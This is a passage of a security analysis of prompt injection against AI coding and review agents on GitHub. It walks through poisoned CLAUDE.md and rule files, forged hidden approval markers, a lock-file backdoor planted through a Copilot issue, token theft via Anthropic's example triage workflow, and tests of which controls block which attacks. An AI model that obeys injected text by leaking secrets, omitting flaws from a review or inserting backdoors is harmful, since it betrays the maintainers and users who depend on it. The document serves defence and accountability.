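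Isbarov and colleagues expect such lists to keep falling behind, because the vendor decides which files the agent treats as instructions and keeps adding new kinds. Gemini CLI, for example, can load custom commands from files in a different format, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as programs. The team didn't test attacks through either.

Anthropic's security guide for the action recommends a simpler arrangement for jobs with access to secrets. The workflow checks out only the base branch or, if the agent needs the contributor's files, puts them in a subfolder. The subfolder may still leave a gap, because under its rule for subfolders Claude Code could load the contributor's CLAUDE.md after opening another file beside it. Maintainers can close the gap with a Claude Code setting that excludes particular instruction files. SecurityWeek reports stricter advice from Adversa,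 which recommends running agents on the main branch after a merge and not on arbitrary pull requests. However, an agent can't then review a contribution before the project accepts it.

GitHub's stricter checkout step covers only certain privileged jobs. GitHub left the ordinary `pull_request` trigger unchanged, so a stranger's instruction file can still reach the runner through it and change the reviewer's verdict.

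GitHub has moved its own reviewing agent in the opposite direction. It announced in July 2026 that Copilot code review now reads instruction files from the contributor's branch instead of the base branch, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them (GitHub, 2026). Copilot also reads CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md. GitHub doesn't say in its documentation whether forks are an exception. If they aren't, a stranger can submit a change together with the instructions for reviewing it. By default, Copilot only comments, so its review doesn't count as a required approval, and a firewall limits its network access. But neither default protects a maintainer who believes a falsely reassuring comment.

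The approved-branch rule also depends on maintainers recognising a harmful file before they merge it. Isbarov and colleagues describe earlier work on poisoned rule files. Rule files give instructions to coding editors, and developers often copy them from public collections. In tests with AIShellJack, a framework from 2025, 314 attacks placed in such files got GitHub Copilot and the Cursor editor to run malicious commands in up to 84% of cases. The Rules File Backdoor, an attack also from 2025, used invisible characters to hide instructions from human reviewers. Once a project had adopted such a file, the agent would load it as legitimate under the approved-branch rule. The effect would also last, because Anthropic warns that an injection in CLAUDE.md returns each time the agent starts.

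### Hidden markers in public threads

Projects also instruct their agents through text that doesn't have to be merged. In Nakibly and Babo's census, about two-thirds of the hidden text aimed at AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments (1,519 items in 178 projects) came from projects directing their own agents through hidden comments, while only 2% of the hidden text was attacks.

In most cases, agents were coordinating with other agents. In one project, each agent posts a hidden claim to a task, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent that claimed first takes the task. In other cases, a maintainer leaves a note for the project's AI reviewer, or a workflow posts an order to it. The rate of such markers in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026. Five projects still account for 56% of the markers, and most of the projects that use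 them are small.

Project insiders and the projects' own bots wrote about 97% of the markers, but anyone who can comment can post an identical one. A program that looks only for the marker would accept a stranger's copy. The most dangerous markers to forge are probably the 47, in ten projects, that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check.

Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a marker a project really uses, and they didn't check whether the programs that read markers also verify the author. The closest case was an issue in a Microsoft project. In a hidden note, the attacker claimed that the issue had already passed review and told the triage model to let it through, but used an invented format. In their offline replay, only one model complied with any attacks. Attempts to forge an agent's verdict were the most successful kind, and the model followed four of the eight.

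### Checking or signing a marker

The simplest remedy is to check which account posted a marker. Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. The tooling can use the platform's record of authors and their roles to remove all other markers before the agent reads the thread. Nakibly and Babo advise against deleting all hidden text, because that would also disable the project's own markers.

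The account that posts a piece of text didn't always write it. Many projects provide templates for issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies a template's hidden comments into each new post, where they appear to be the visitor's text. Of 13,141 items that Nakibly and Babo's classifiers identified as aimed at agents, 60% consisted entirely of such copies. A filter based on the posting account would discard them, even though the maintainers wrote them. It could also reject a maintainer's own marker, because GitHub lists members of an organisation as ordinary contributors if they keep their membership private.

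A stranger might also persuade a triage agent to include a forged marker in its reply. If that agent posts under the same bot account as the project's other agents, the marker would pass the check.

Signing markers could prevent forgery. The program that writes a marker would add a code computed from the marker's contents and a secret key, and the program that reads the marker would recompute the code and reject any mismatch. The signed contents would have to include the issue number and the time so that a stranger couldn't copy a genuine approval into another thread or reuse an old one. The tooling can add and check signatures, but the key has to stay in a job that doesn't read strangers' text, and the platform can enforce that separation. The signing program would also have to check independently that an approval is justified, because signing whatever the agent requests would make a forged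 marker look genuine.

Nakibly and Babo prefer to grant permission through a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. GitHub would then reject a stranger's attempt to set it, and the agent wouldn't have to judge whether text was authentic. This works only if the project also prevents any agent that reads strangers' posts from setting the signal.

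## How much usefulness does each control cost?

A control is worth having only if the agent can still do most of its job. The strictest ways of separating instructions from data do poorly by this measure. With its policies on, CaMeL finished fewer than half of the ordinary tasks in several tests. Most controls a maintainer can apply today are much simpler, and Isbarov and colleagues measured how well several of them block attacks and how much they disrupt legitimate work.

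### Nine attacks and five ordinary reviews

Isbarov and colleagues tested each control against nine attacks that arrive in a pull request. Four steal a credential and four manipulate the reviewer's judgement. In each group, three attacks use an instruction file and one uses the pull request's text. The ninth attack, called denial of wallet, only runs up the owner's bill.

The team also gave the agents five ordinary jobs: reviewing vulnerable code, noticing missing tests, recognising a false alarm about a leaked secret, checking the fix for a security flaw, and noticing that documentation no longer matches the code. They ran every scenario five times under each control. The table counts scenarios, not runs.

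| Control | Jobs completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Which attacks still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Not storing the token at checkout | 5 | 6 | Theft of the Gemini key, four judgement manipulations, denial of wallet |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four judgement manipulations, denial of wallet |
| Removing Markdown files | 4 | 3 | Both attacks through the pull request's text, denial of wallet |
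| Filtering by author | 4 | 0 | None |
| Advice-only permissions | 4 | 9 | All |
| Token setting, tool restriction and Markdown removal | 4 | 2 | Judgement manipulation through the pull request's text, denial of wallet |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | None |

All nine attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the first row is a baseline rather than a finding. Nine attacks are too few to give general rates, so the results show only which of these attacks each control covers.

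The token setting, a single line in the workflow, offers the best trade-off between security and usefulness in the table. It stopped three of the four thefts. It broke nothing, because a reviewer doesn't need the token that the checkout step would otherwise store on the runner. The fourth theft takes the key to Google's model service from the running Gemini CLI, which the checkout step doesn't control. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the setting for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent.

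Restricting tools stopped all four thefts, since each needs a shell command to read the credential. It also broke the one ordinary job that needs a shell. It had no effect on judgement manipulation, because a reviewer doesn't need a shell to leave something out of a review.

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped all six attacks through instruction files, because it deletes the contributor's CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md before the agent can load it. It also deletes the project's ordinary documentation, so the agent can't review changes to it. A filter that checks which files a pull request changes may be less disruptive, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that an attacker can get past it by also changing some source code in the same pull request.

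Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining tool restriction, Markdown removal and the token setting for projects that want automatic review of outside contributions. Tool restriction and Markdown removal each break one job, and the combination also breaks only one, so they apparently break the same job, probably the documentation check. Judging by the attacks each control stops, the token setting and Markdown removal alone would leave the same two attacks possible as all three controls together. Tool restriction is still worth adding because it breaks no further jobs here and protects credentials stored in places the other two controls don't cover.

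### What the author filter refuses

Only the author filter stopped all nine attacks. It runs the agent only for people on a trusted list, and every attack in the set comes from outside that list. Isbarov and colleagues call this result a property of their test set. The filter does not protect against a harmful instruction file that a maintainer has already merged.

The filter's score of four jobs out of five also understates how much usefulness many projects would lose. The filter denies the service to all outside contributors, so four of the five test jobs presumably came from trusted accounts. A company's internal repository would lose almost no usefulness, but an open-source project that gets most of its pull requests from strangers would lose most of the reason for having the agent.

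In the table, adding the other three controls to the author filter loses another job and stops no further attack, so on these results alone it would be a mistake. The added controls help in cases the test set leaves out, such as a poisoned file already in the project or an attacker who has taken over a trusted account.

Advice-only permissions prevent the agent from merging a pull request by itself. This is valuable, but the table doesn't show the benefit because none of the nine attacks involves a merge. The agent can still publish a credential or a misleading review.

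Only the author filter stops denial of wallet. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters, and the agent sends that text to the model again at every step. One such pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, so the owner would pay something even if the model refused every time. Isbarov and colleagues project a cost of $32 to $111 for a hundred of them. A limit on input size would reduce the bill but would also turn away large legitimate contributions. Most projects could tolerate this attack more easily than the other one that the recommended combination fails to stop.

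### A flaw the reviewer passes over

The other attack that survives is judgement manipulation, as in the test where a contributor's CLAUDE.md stopped Claude from reporting the timing flaw in the form-protection module. A comment just above the flawed line also claimed that the comparison prevents timing attacks, but Claude still reported the flaw when the comment was there without the CLAUDE.md.

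The steered review needs the same permissions as the honest one. Permissions can block an agent's actions, but they can't make a reviewer mention a flaw. The omission is also hard to measure, because it leaves no trace in the repository that a program could check. Isbarov and colleagues had another model judge the reviews and then read every reported verdict themselves.

Removing Markdown stops the three versions that use a file. The version in the pull request's text worked on only three of the nine models, so for that version the choice of model matters more than any permission. A workflow could also withhold the description from the reviewing agent, but the agent then couldn't check whether the code does what its author says, and an attacker could put the same false claim in a code comment.

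The harm a misleading review does depends on how the project uses it. Copilot's reviews were only advice until September 2026, when administrators gained the option to count its approval towards the number a pull request needs before merging. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), this is off by default, new commits cancel the approval, and administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. With the option on, an attacker who manipulates the review gains an approval that counts towards merging, as well as misleading a maintainer. A project that lets Copilot approve documentation should keep instruction files off the list, since they are Markdown too.

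### A backdoor in a lock file

Coding agents have a similar weakness. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a stranger's GitHub issue could lead Copilot to propose code with a backdoor. Its *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes the demonstration, which used a small web application the company had written for it. The issue asked for Spanish and French versions of the site, but it also contained instructions that Copilot received and GitHub's page didn't display.

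After a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent opened a pull request with the translations. It also changed the lock file, a generated list of the exact packages a program installs and where to download them. One entry now pointed to a malicious copy of a legitimate package, which would let the attacker run commands on the server once the maintainer merged and deployed the change. Programmers rarely read lock files closely, and a change to one would not seem out of place in a pull request that adds translations.

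Copilot was permitted to open a pull request. The attack succeeds if the maintainer assumes that the agent will read only what the issue displays, and later that the lock file needs no review.

It isn't clear whether this still works. GitHub says in its documentation that Copilot's code now goes through a security scan and a second review by Copilot, and that GitHub checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and serious flaws. A person has to merge the pull request, and whoever requested it can't give a required approval. But a new backdoor behind a familiar package name might not be in any database.

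GitHub also filters hidden text such as HTML comments. Trail of Bits found that filter in 2025 and hid its instructions elsewhere in the page's markup. GitHub hasn't documented whether the filter now covers that part of the markup, and nobody seems to have published a retest. Guan's attack on Copilot, published in April 2026, used a hidden comment, so the filter may not have covered every route. In its principles for agents, GitHub promises only to "attempt to remove" invisible text.

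### What human approval prevents and delays

The steered review and the backdoored patch both cause harm when a person accepts them. A project can also involve a person before the agent starts, for example by having GitHub hold a workflow run from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it.

Isbarov and colleagues left maintainer approval out of their table because it changes the service from automatic review to review on request. The agent can't leak a token, mislead anyone or spend money unless a maintainer approves the run. Once approved, it has the same permissions and reads the same text as it would without this control, so approval protects the project only as well as the maintainer can spot an attack by reading the contribution. The contributor also has to wait for approval, perhaps for days in a volunteer project.

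The delay also affects agents that write code. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and doesn't run a project's automated tests on its changes until a person approves. GitHub concedes in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that it therefore takes longer to find out whether the code passes its tests. Since March, administrators have been able to turn off the requirement, but doing so risks exposing any secrets the Actions workflows can access.

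In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan expects some developers to tire of approving and to write a program that does it. That seems likely, since only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. Khan contrasts Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies. Workflows that Dependabot triggers get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, so safety depends much less on anyone's attention.

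Khan also found an attack that even a careful maintainer couldn't have detected. In May 2025 an attacker could post a genuine feature request, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and edit it in the seconds before Copilot read it. The attacker could then restore the original and delete the record of the edit. Checking the raw text behind the page before assigning the request wouldn't have helped, because the attacker hadn't yet added the malicious text.

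The text led Copilot to write a new workflow that would expose the project's secrets. GitHub required approval for runs that Copilot started, but not for runs that someone else started on Copilot's branch, so the attacker could start the workflow. GitHub fixed the approval gap within two days of the report and the editing trick in July 2025.

Khan distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could check. The editing trick made the text impossible to check. In the demonstration, the instructions were in the tail of a long link, which a maintainer can read but probably won't. GitHub doesn't regard prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so it leaves the maintainer to check that kind of text. An approval screen would be more useful if it showed the exact text the agent will receive, including the full links, and the agent then received a saved copy of that text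 instead of fetching the issue again.

Some approval features aren't meant to provide security. In July 2026, GitHub added a panel where a triage agent's proposed labels and other changes can wait for a maintainer's approval (GitHub, 2026). The agent rates its confidence in each change, and by default GitHub applies the high-confidence ones immediately. An issue that misleads the agent about the right label could presumably also make it confident in the wrong one. GitHub states that these approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the panel.

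### Meta's Rule of Two

If a person can't check everything, the designer has to decide what the agent should do without. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
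- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to state changes, so it also covers an agent that deletes files or alters code.

The rule helps explain the losses in usefulness that Isbarov and colleagues measured. The token setting doesn't reduce usefulness because it removes sensitive access that the reviewer doesn't use. The author filter does reduce it because it removes untrusted input, which is most of what the agent is there to read in a public project.

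A triage agent has to read strangers' issues and label or answer them, so it should give up sensitive access. Cline's assistant had such access, and Isbarov and colleagues show that a stranger's issue got it to list the owner's private repositories. Anyone could start the assistant by mentioning it in a comment. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with agents, recommends a triage agent that reads outsiders' posts but can only label and comment.

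*L3M* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement that uses a quarantined reader. The triage agent receives only an answer of yes, no or unclear to one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. It gets no other information from the report, so it can't ask the reporter a sensible follow-up question.

A review agent also takes a stranger's work as input and produces a public comment, so sensitive access is the property to remove. The job can run with a read-only token and no secrets, behind a proxy that holds the model key, while a separate job posts the review. If the project counts the agent's approval towards merging, the agent can again influence something sensitive and has all three properties. Meta's rule would then require a person to check the approval, which would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

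A coding agent that works directly on an important repository needs access and the ability to make changes, so it has to give up untrusted input. Meta's example is an internal coding agent whose input is filtered to data from approved authors, with a human process for releasing material that was wrongly blocked. In a public project, this means somebody has to read and endorse a stranger's bug report before the agent receives it. The project could instead let the agent read the report in a sandbox without credentials and have a person review the patch. The reviewer would then have to catch changes like the one Trail of Bits put in the lock file.

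### Objections to the rule

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

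The reply answers the objection to the rule but makes the rule harder to satisfy. A public repository contains nothing private, but its code affects everyone who installs the program, so an agent that can change that code has sensitive access by Ayzenberg's definition. Even a triage agent that adds labels may have sensitive access if a label can start another workflow. For most repository agents, the rule therefore means choosing between reading strangers' text and being able to affect anything important.

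*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) raises a different objection, that the rule examines one agent at a time. Several agents may each satisfy the rule yet together pass a stranger's text to an agent that can act on it. The paper proposes mapping how text can travel between agents. A team fails the check if both untrusted text and private data can reach an agent that can change state. In the paper's example, a team of agents that pays bills fails this check. It passes after a redesign in which a program extracts a few fields from what a sender wrote and no model reads the rest.

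Repository agents need this check because projects often connect them. In GitHub's guide, the triage agent decides which work goes to the agents that change code. If its label alone counted as an endorsement, a stranger who misled the triage agent could get an issue passed to a more powerful agent. Starting a new session doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI's Codex workflow used a separate run for each stage, but the first run could still leave instructions for the second in a shared folder.

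Meta acknowledges other limits. The rule isn't meant to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A false review could be one of these. Users may also approve requests without reading them, and some background jobs can't easily wait for a person. Meta is researching whether other models could supervise such jobs, but a supervising model would also have to resist the attacker's text.

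## Who is responsible when the boundary fails?

Meta wrote its Rule of Two for an agent's designer, but an AI company, GitHub and a maintainer each design part of a repository agent. When a stranger's text causes the agent to leak a credential, each of them can point to something another should have done.

### Components and duties

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the intelligence, and the harness supplies the model's instructions and guardrails. Tools are the services and applications the model can use. The environment is the product the agent runs in, plus the files, websites and systems it can reach there. Anthropic notes that policy discussion mostly concerns the model, although an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

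Anthropic says that its own safeguards "are not a guarantee", even together, and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. It concludes that security depends on choices by everyone involved, but it doesn't assign each component to an owner. Almost any failure depends on choices by everyone involved, so this conclusion doesn't help to decide whose mistake a particular failure was.

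The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, came closer to an answer in June. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes what each party can contribute. The paper doesn't discuss GitHub specifically, so the last column below applies its roles to a typical GitHub job.

| Party | What the Forum suggests | Who this is in a GitHub job |
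|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anticipate how people will deploy the model, assess the general risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection | Anthropic, Google or OpenAI |
| Deployer | Sandbox the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs where appropriate | The maintainer who adds the workflow |
| Tool or harness provider | Nothing specific | Usually the same company as the developer |
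| Third party the agent deals with | Possibly detect how much authority the agent has | GitHub |
| User | Decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant | The maintainer, or whoever calls on the agent |

The deployer has the most to do, and in an open-source project the deployer may be a volunteer who copied an example. The harness provider has no stated duty, although the Forum calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. Most of the flaws that Meged demonstrated were in the harness. The Forum also says that guidance for each party should fit the layers that party directly controls. By that standard, a maintainer shouldn't be held responsible for a mistake in a vendor's permission checker.

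### A trusted folder that later changes

Vendors have had to decide where their responsibility ends. In February 2026 the security company Mindgard sent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google nearly the same complaint about their command-line agents. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a developer who trusts a project's folder when its settings are harmless. Months later, somebody changes a settings file so that it starts a different program. The developer downloads the latest version of the project and opens the agent, which runs the new program without asking again.

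All three companies closed the report without classifying it as a bug. By Mindgard's account, Anthropic replied that trusting a folder includes trusting what the project later puts there, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also said that the user had already trusted the repository, and added that repeated prompts would tire people, especially if several developer tools each prompted them about the same change. Google said the behaviour was intended.

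Mindgard answers that the on-screen question concerns the folder as it is today and doesn't mention future changes or future contributors. Reviewers may also miss one changed word in a settings file when a pull request touches forty files. Mindgard proposes that the agent store a fingerprint of the relevant files, check it at each start, and show the user any change and who made it. On the concern that this would tire people, it points out that these settings rarely change, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week.

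The vendors' position is strongest when the hostile change has passed the project's review. Someone who can get a malicious settings file merged could probably also merge a malicious test script, which developers would run even without an agent. The vendors' position is weaker on whether it's practical to ask users to renew their trust after settings change. When Check Point reported a similar flaw in the Cursor editor in 2025, Cursor fixed it within 13 days. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's settings but doesn't use it to withdraw trust. Anthropic has defended lasting trust by pointing to VS Code, but VS Code asks again when a project's tool server configuration changes.

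A new prompt wouldn't stop every attack, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. But it would show users what they were accepting, and the vendors' argument depends on users having accepted it.

Anthropic gave a similar answer to Adversa AI about TrustFall, the report on tool servers that start as soon as a user trusts a folder. It said that users who accept the trust prompt consent to the project's whole configuration. Adversa doesn't dispute that boundary, but objects that the prompt doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to and that Anthropic treats project settings inconsistently. A project's settings can't turn on auto mode. If they would switch off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a red warning with refusal as the default answer. The settings that start a project's tool servers get neither protection, although those servers run outside any sandbox.

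In automated GitHub jobs, where nobody can consent, Anthropic took responsibility for the trust boundary by making its action load the project's settings from the base branch.

### Three responses to Meged

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all changed something after Meged's reports, but they accepted different amounts of responsibility. Anthropic told Meged that one gap, which let Claude read any file on the runner, was outside its threat model because it had never meant the list of read-only commands as a security barrier. Its documentation supports this reply, since Anthropic states there that Claude Code can read files outside the project's folder, for example to use system libraries, and is confined to the folder only when writing. But Claude Code did block some commands from reading outside the folder, so a maintainer who saw it refuse could reasonably have concluded that reading was confined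 too.

Anthropic treated a different file-reading gap as its own to fix. Microsoft (2026) reported on April 29 that Claude Code's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox that confined the shell, so it could read the job's credentials. In a test workflow, Microsoft had used this gap to steal a key, disguised so that neither the model nor GitHub's scanner recognised it. Six days after the report, Anthropic released a version that refuses to open the sensitive system files. Anthropic seems to regard broad reading as a feature and a demonstrated theft of secrets as a flaw. This works for sorting bug reports, but maintainers can't easily plan around it because they learn which reads are dangerous only after a researcher has shown it.

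Google went further than the other vendors and changed the default for everyone, as critics had wanted the others to do. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, automated runs of Gemini CLI now follow the rule that already applied on a developer's machine, where somebody has to declare a folder trusted. This is narrower than the redesign of the tool's trust model that Meged described in the talk.

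The advisory then leaves the remaining decision to the maintainer. It says the maintainer should declare the folder trusted, but should first harden the workflow using Google's guidance if it handles untrusted input. The program can't check whether anyone did the hardening. A maintainer who sets the variable just to get a broken workflow running again also restores the old automatic loading of the folder's settings. Google doesn't mention asking again when those settings change, so the update doesn't appear to address Mindgard's complaint either.

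OpenAI, by contrast, was both the vendor and the deployer, because the vulnerable Codex workflow ran in its own repository. Splitting the workflow into two jobs fixed that repository, but a Codex update can't restructure other projects' workflows, so projects with the same design have to find and fix the problem themselves.

Fixes to the tools reach more users, though not all of them. Anthropic's advisory on the download-counter flaw, which GitLab reproduces, says that users with automatic updates had already received the fix. For a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub action, OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* has a similar notice for projects that follow a moving version label instead of pinning one version.

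### The example that maintainers copied

Anthropic's GitHub action normally starts only for people with write access to the repository. But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reported that Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage let any account start the action. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found the same setting in Anthropic's own repositories. According to a comment in the example, the setting was needed to triage issues opened by outsiders.

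Anthropic's security documentation called the setting a significant risk and reserved it for workflows with extremely limited permissions. Its example was a workflow that labels issues and can write only to issues. A maintainer who carefully read both the warning and the example would have concluded that the example was safe.

RyotaK explains that a token that can write to issues can also edit or delete other people's issues. The job also holds the project's Anthropic key, which is valuable in itself. By default, the action published a summary of the agent's work on a page that anyone could read, so an agent misled into including the token in that summary would expose it to the attacker. With that token, the attacker could wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help in an issue, then edit the issue before Claude read it. A second workflow, with much greater access, would then treat the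 attacker's text as the trusted user's. The mistake in this step was checking who had opened the issue but not who had last changed it.

Many projects inherited the configuration from the example. Attackers exploited variants of it before RyotaK published the report in June. RyotaK lists Cline among the victims, although Khan's account does not confirm how the intruder got in.

Anthropic changed the action even though its documentation had already warned users. It turned off the public summary by default, removed credentials from the environment of programs that Claude starts, and made the action ignore posts edited after the workflow begins. The fixes took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. Anthropic paid $4,800 in total for these reports and for the related flaw in how the action checked bots. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 separate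 ways past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against opening the action to everyone.

### What a volunteer can be expected to know

The vendors' current documentation describes the danger openly, but some of its advice is hard to follow. Anthropic's security guide for the action recommends that maintainers review the raw content of everything outsiders submit before Claude processes it. For a triage agent, this would mean reading each new issue in full, which is the work the agent was meant to save. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* similarly tells maintainers to check input for hidden text before Codex receives it, and to prefer trusted events or explicit approval over letting everyone start the agent. A project that fully follows either vendor's advice can't have unattended triage of strangers' issues, which is what Anthropic's example set up.

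Restrictive defaults and the absence of risky options protect people who never read the documentation. By default, only people with write access can run OpenAI's action. According to OpenAI's security guide, a maintainer who wants to allow other bots has to list each one by name because the setting doesn't accept a wildcard. Anthropic's action accepts a wildcard for bots, but its guide warns that on a public repository this might let an app created by anyone start the agent with its own prompt.

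A component's name can also mislead. Anthropic offers a lower-level action, claude-code-base-action, alongside the usual claude-code-action. The lower-level one doesn't check who started the workflow or restore the project's settings from the base branch. Someone who picks it by mistake loses both protections, but the workflow still runs normally.

It seems fair to expect a maintainer to know who can open an issue, which secrets the workflow file passes to the job, and what the documentation says about a setting they have changed. It seems less fair to expect them to know the tooling's internals, since a volunteer who set up triage on a weekend could hardly examine those better than Microsoft's researchers did. When the researchers looked for flaws in Claude Code's action from the outside, an hour of automated analysis by a leading AI model found nothing useful. They found the gap in the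 file-reading tool only after they gave the model the action's source code and the obscured code of the software underneath it, and directed its work.

### Guidance from public bodies

Official advice on these flaws has also gone to the organisations that use the tools. After Google's disclosure, the UAE Cyber Security Council told these organisations to upgrade Gemini CLI immediately, review their GitHub workflows, enable explicit trust for folders and harden their automated jobs against untrusted input. The security alert closely follows Google's own instructions and doesn't set out what Google owes its users.

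The US National Security Agency issued guidance in May 2026 on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites it to support the point that controls on these connections depend on careful implementation as well as the protocol. That places some responsibility on whoever builds and configures each connection.

In March, Anthropic answered a request for information on agent security from NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic proposed in its April article that NIST and similar bodies maintain shared tests of resistance to prompt injection, since each company now tests its own systems in its own way and nobody verifies the results independently. Shared tests would make it more reasonable to hold a maintainer responsible for choosing a weak agent, though they wouldn't allocate blame.

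### Fixing a fault once or knowing the risk

The strongest reason to hold vendors and GitHub responsible is that they can fix a fault once for everyone. A safer default in Anthropic's action reaches every project that follows the moving version label, whereas a warning helps only the maintainers who read, understand and act on it. GitHub's read-only cache for untrusted jobs also protects projects whose maintainers have never heard of cache poisoning. Vendors also receive the researchers' reports, so they usually learn of a flaw long before their users do.

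But a vendor has to choose one default for very different projects. Unlike the vendor, the maintainer knows whether a workflow reads strangers' issues or only colleagues' pull requests, and whether a token can publish a package that millions of people install. GitLost, for example, depended on a token that the workflow's owner had added. If a vendor blocked every combination that could be dangerous somewhere, it would also block internal projects where only employees can write to the agent. The Forum therefore leaves deployers to weigh usability against security.

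Someone who knows about a risk should be held responsible for it only if they can also control it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects several organisations' replies to a complaint by the company OX Security about how Model Context Protocol software starts local programs. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, replied that an application's author must validate and sanitise untrusted input. FastMCP pointed to the protocol's specification, and Cursor pointed to the user, who has to accept any change to the file that lists the tool servers. Cursor's answer is the most defensible because its users at least get to see the change. LangChain's is weaker because an application's author can check that a field contains a number but can't reliably sanitise a bug report.

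It would be reasonable to hold vendors responsible for what their programs do by default and in published examples. Maintainers should be responsible for the access they add, but only if the vendor has said plainly what that access exposes. By this standard, Anthropic was responsible for the leak through its public summary page, no matter how clearly its guide labelled the setting as risky. The owner was mainly responsible for GitLost, although GitHub accepted a combination it had enough information to reject. Anthropic and Cline share responsibility for Cline's case, because Anthropic's example treated letting any account start a triage agent as normal practice, and Cline gave its agent far more tools than the job needed.
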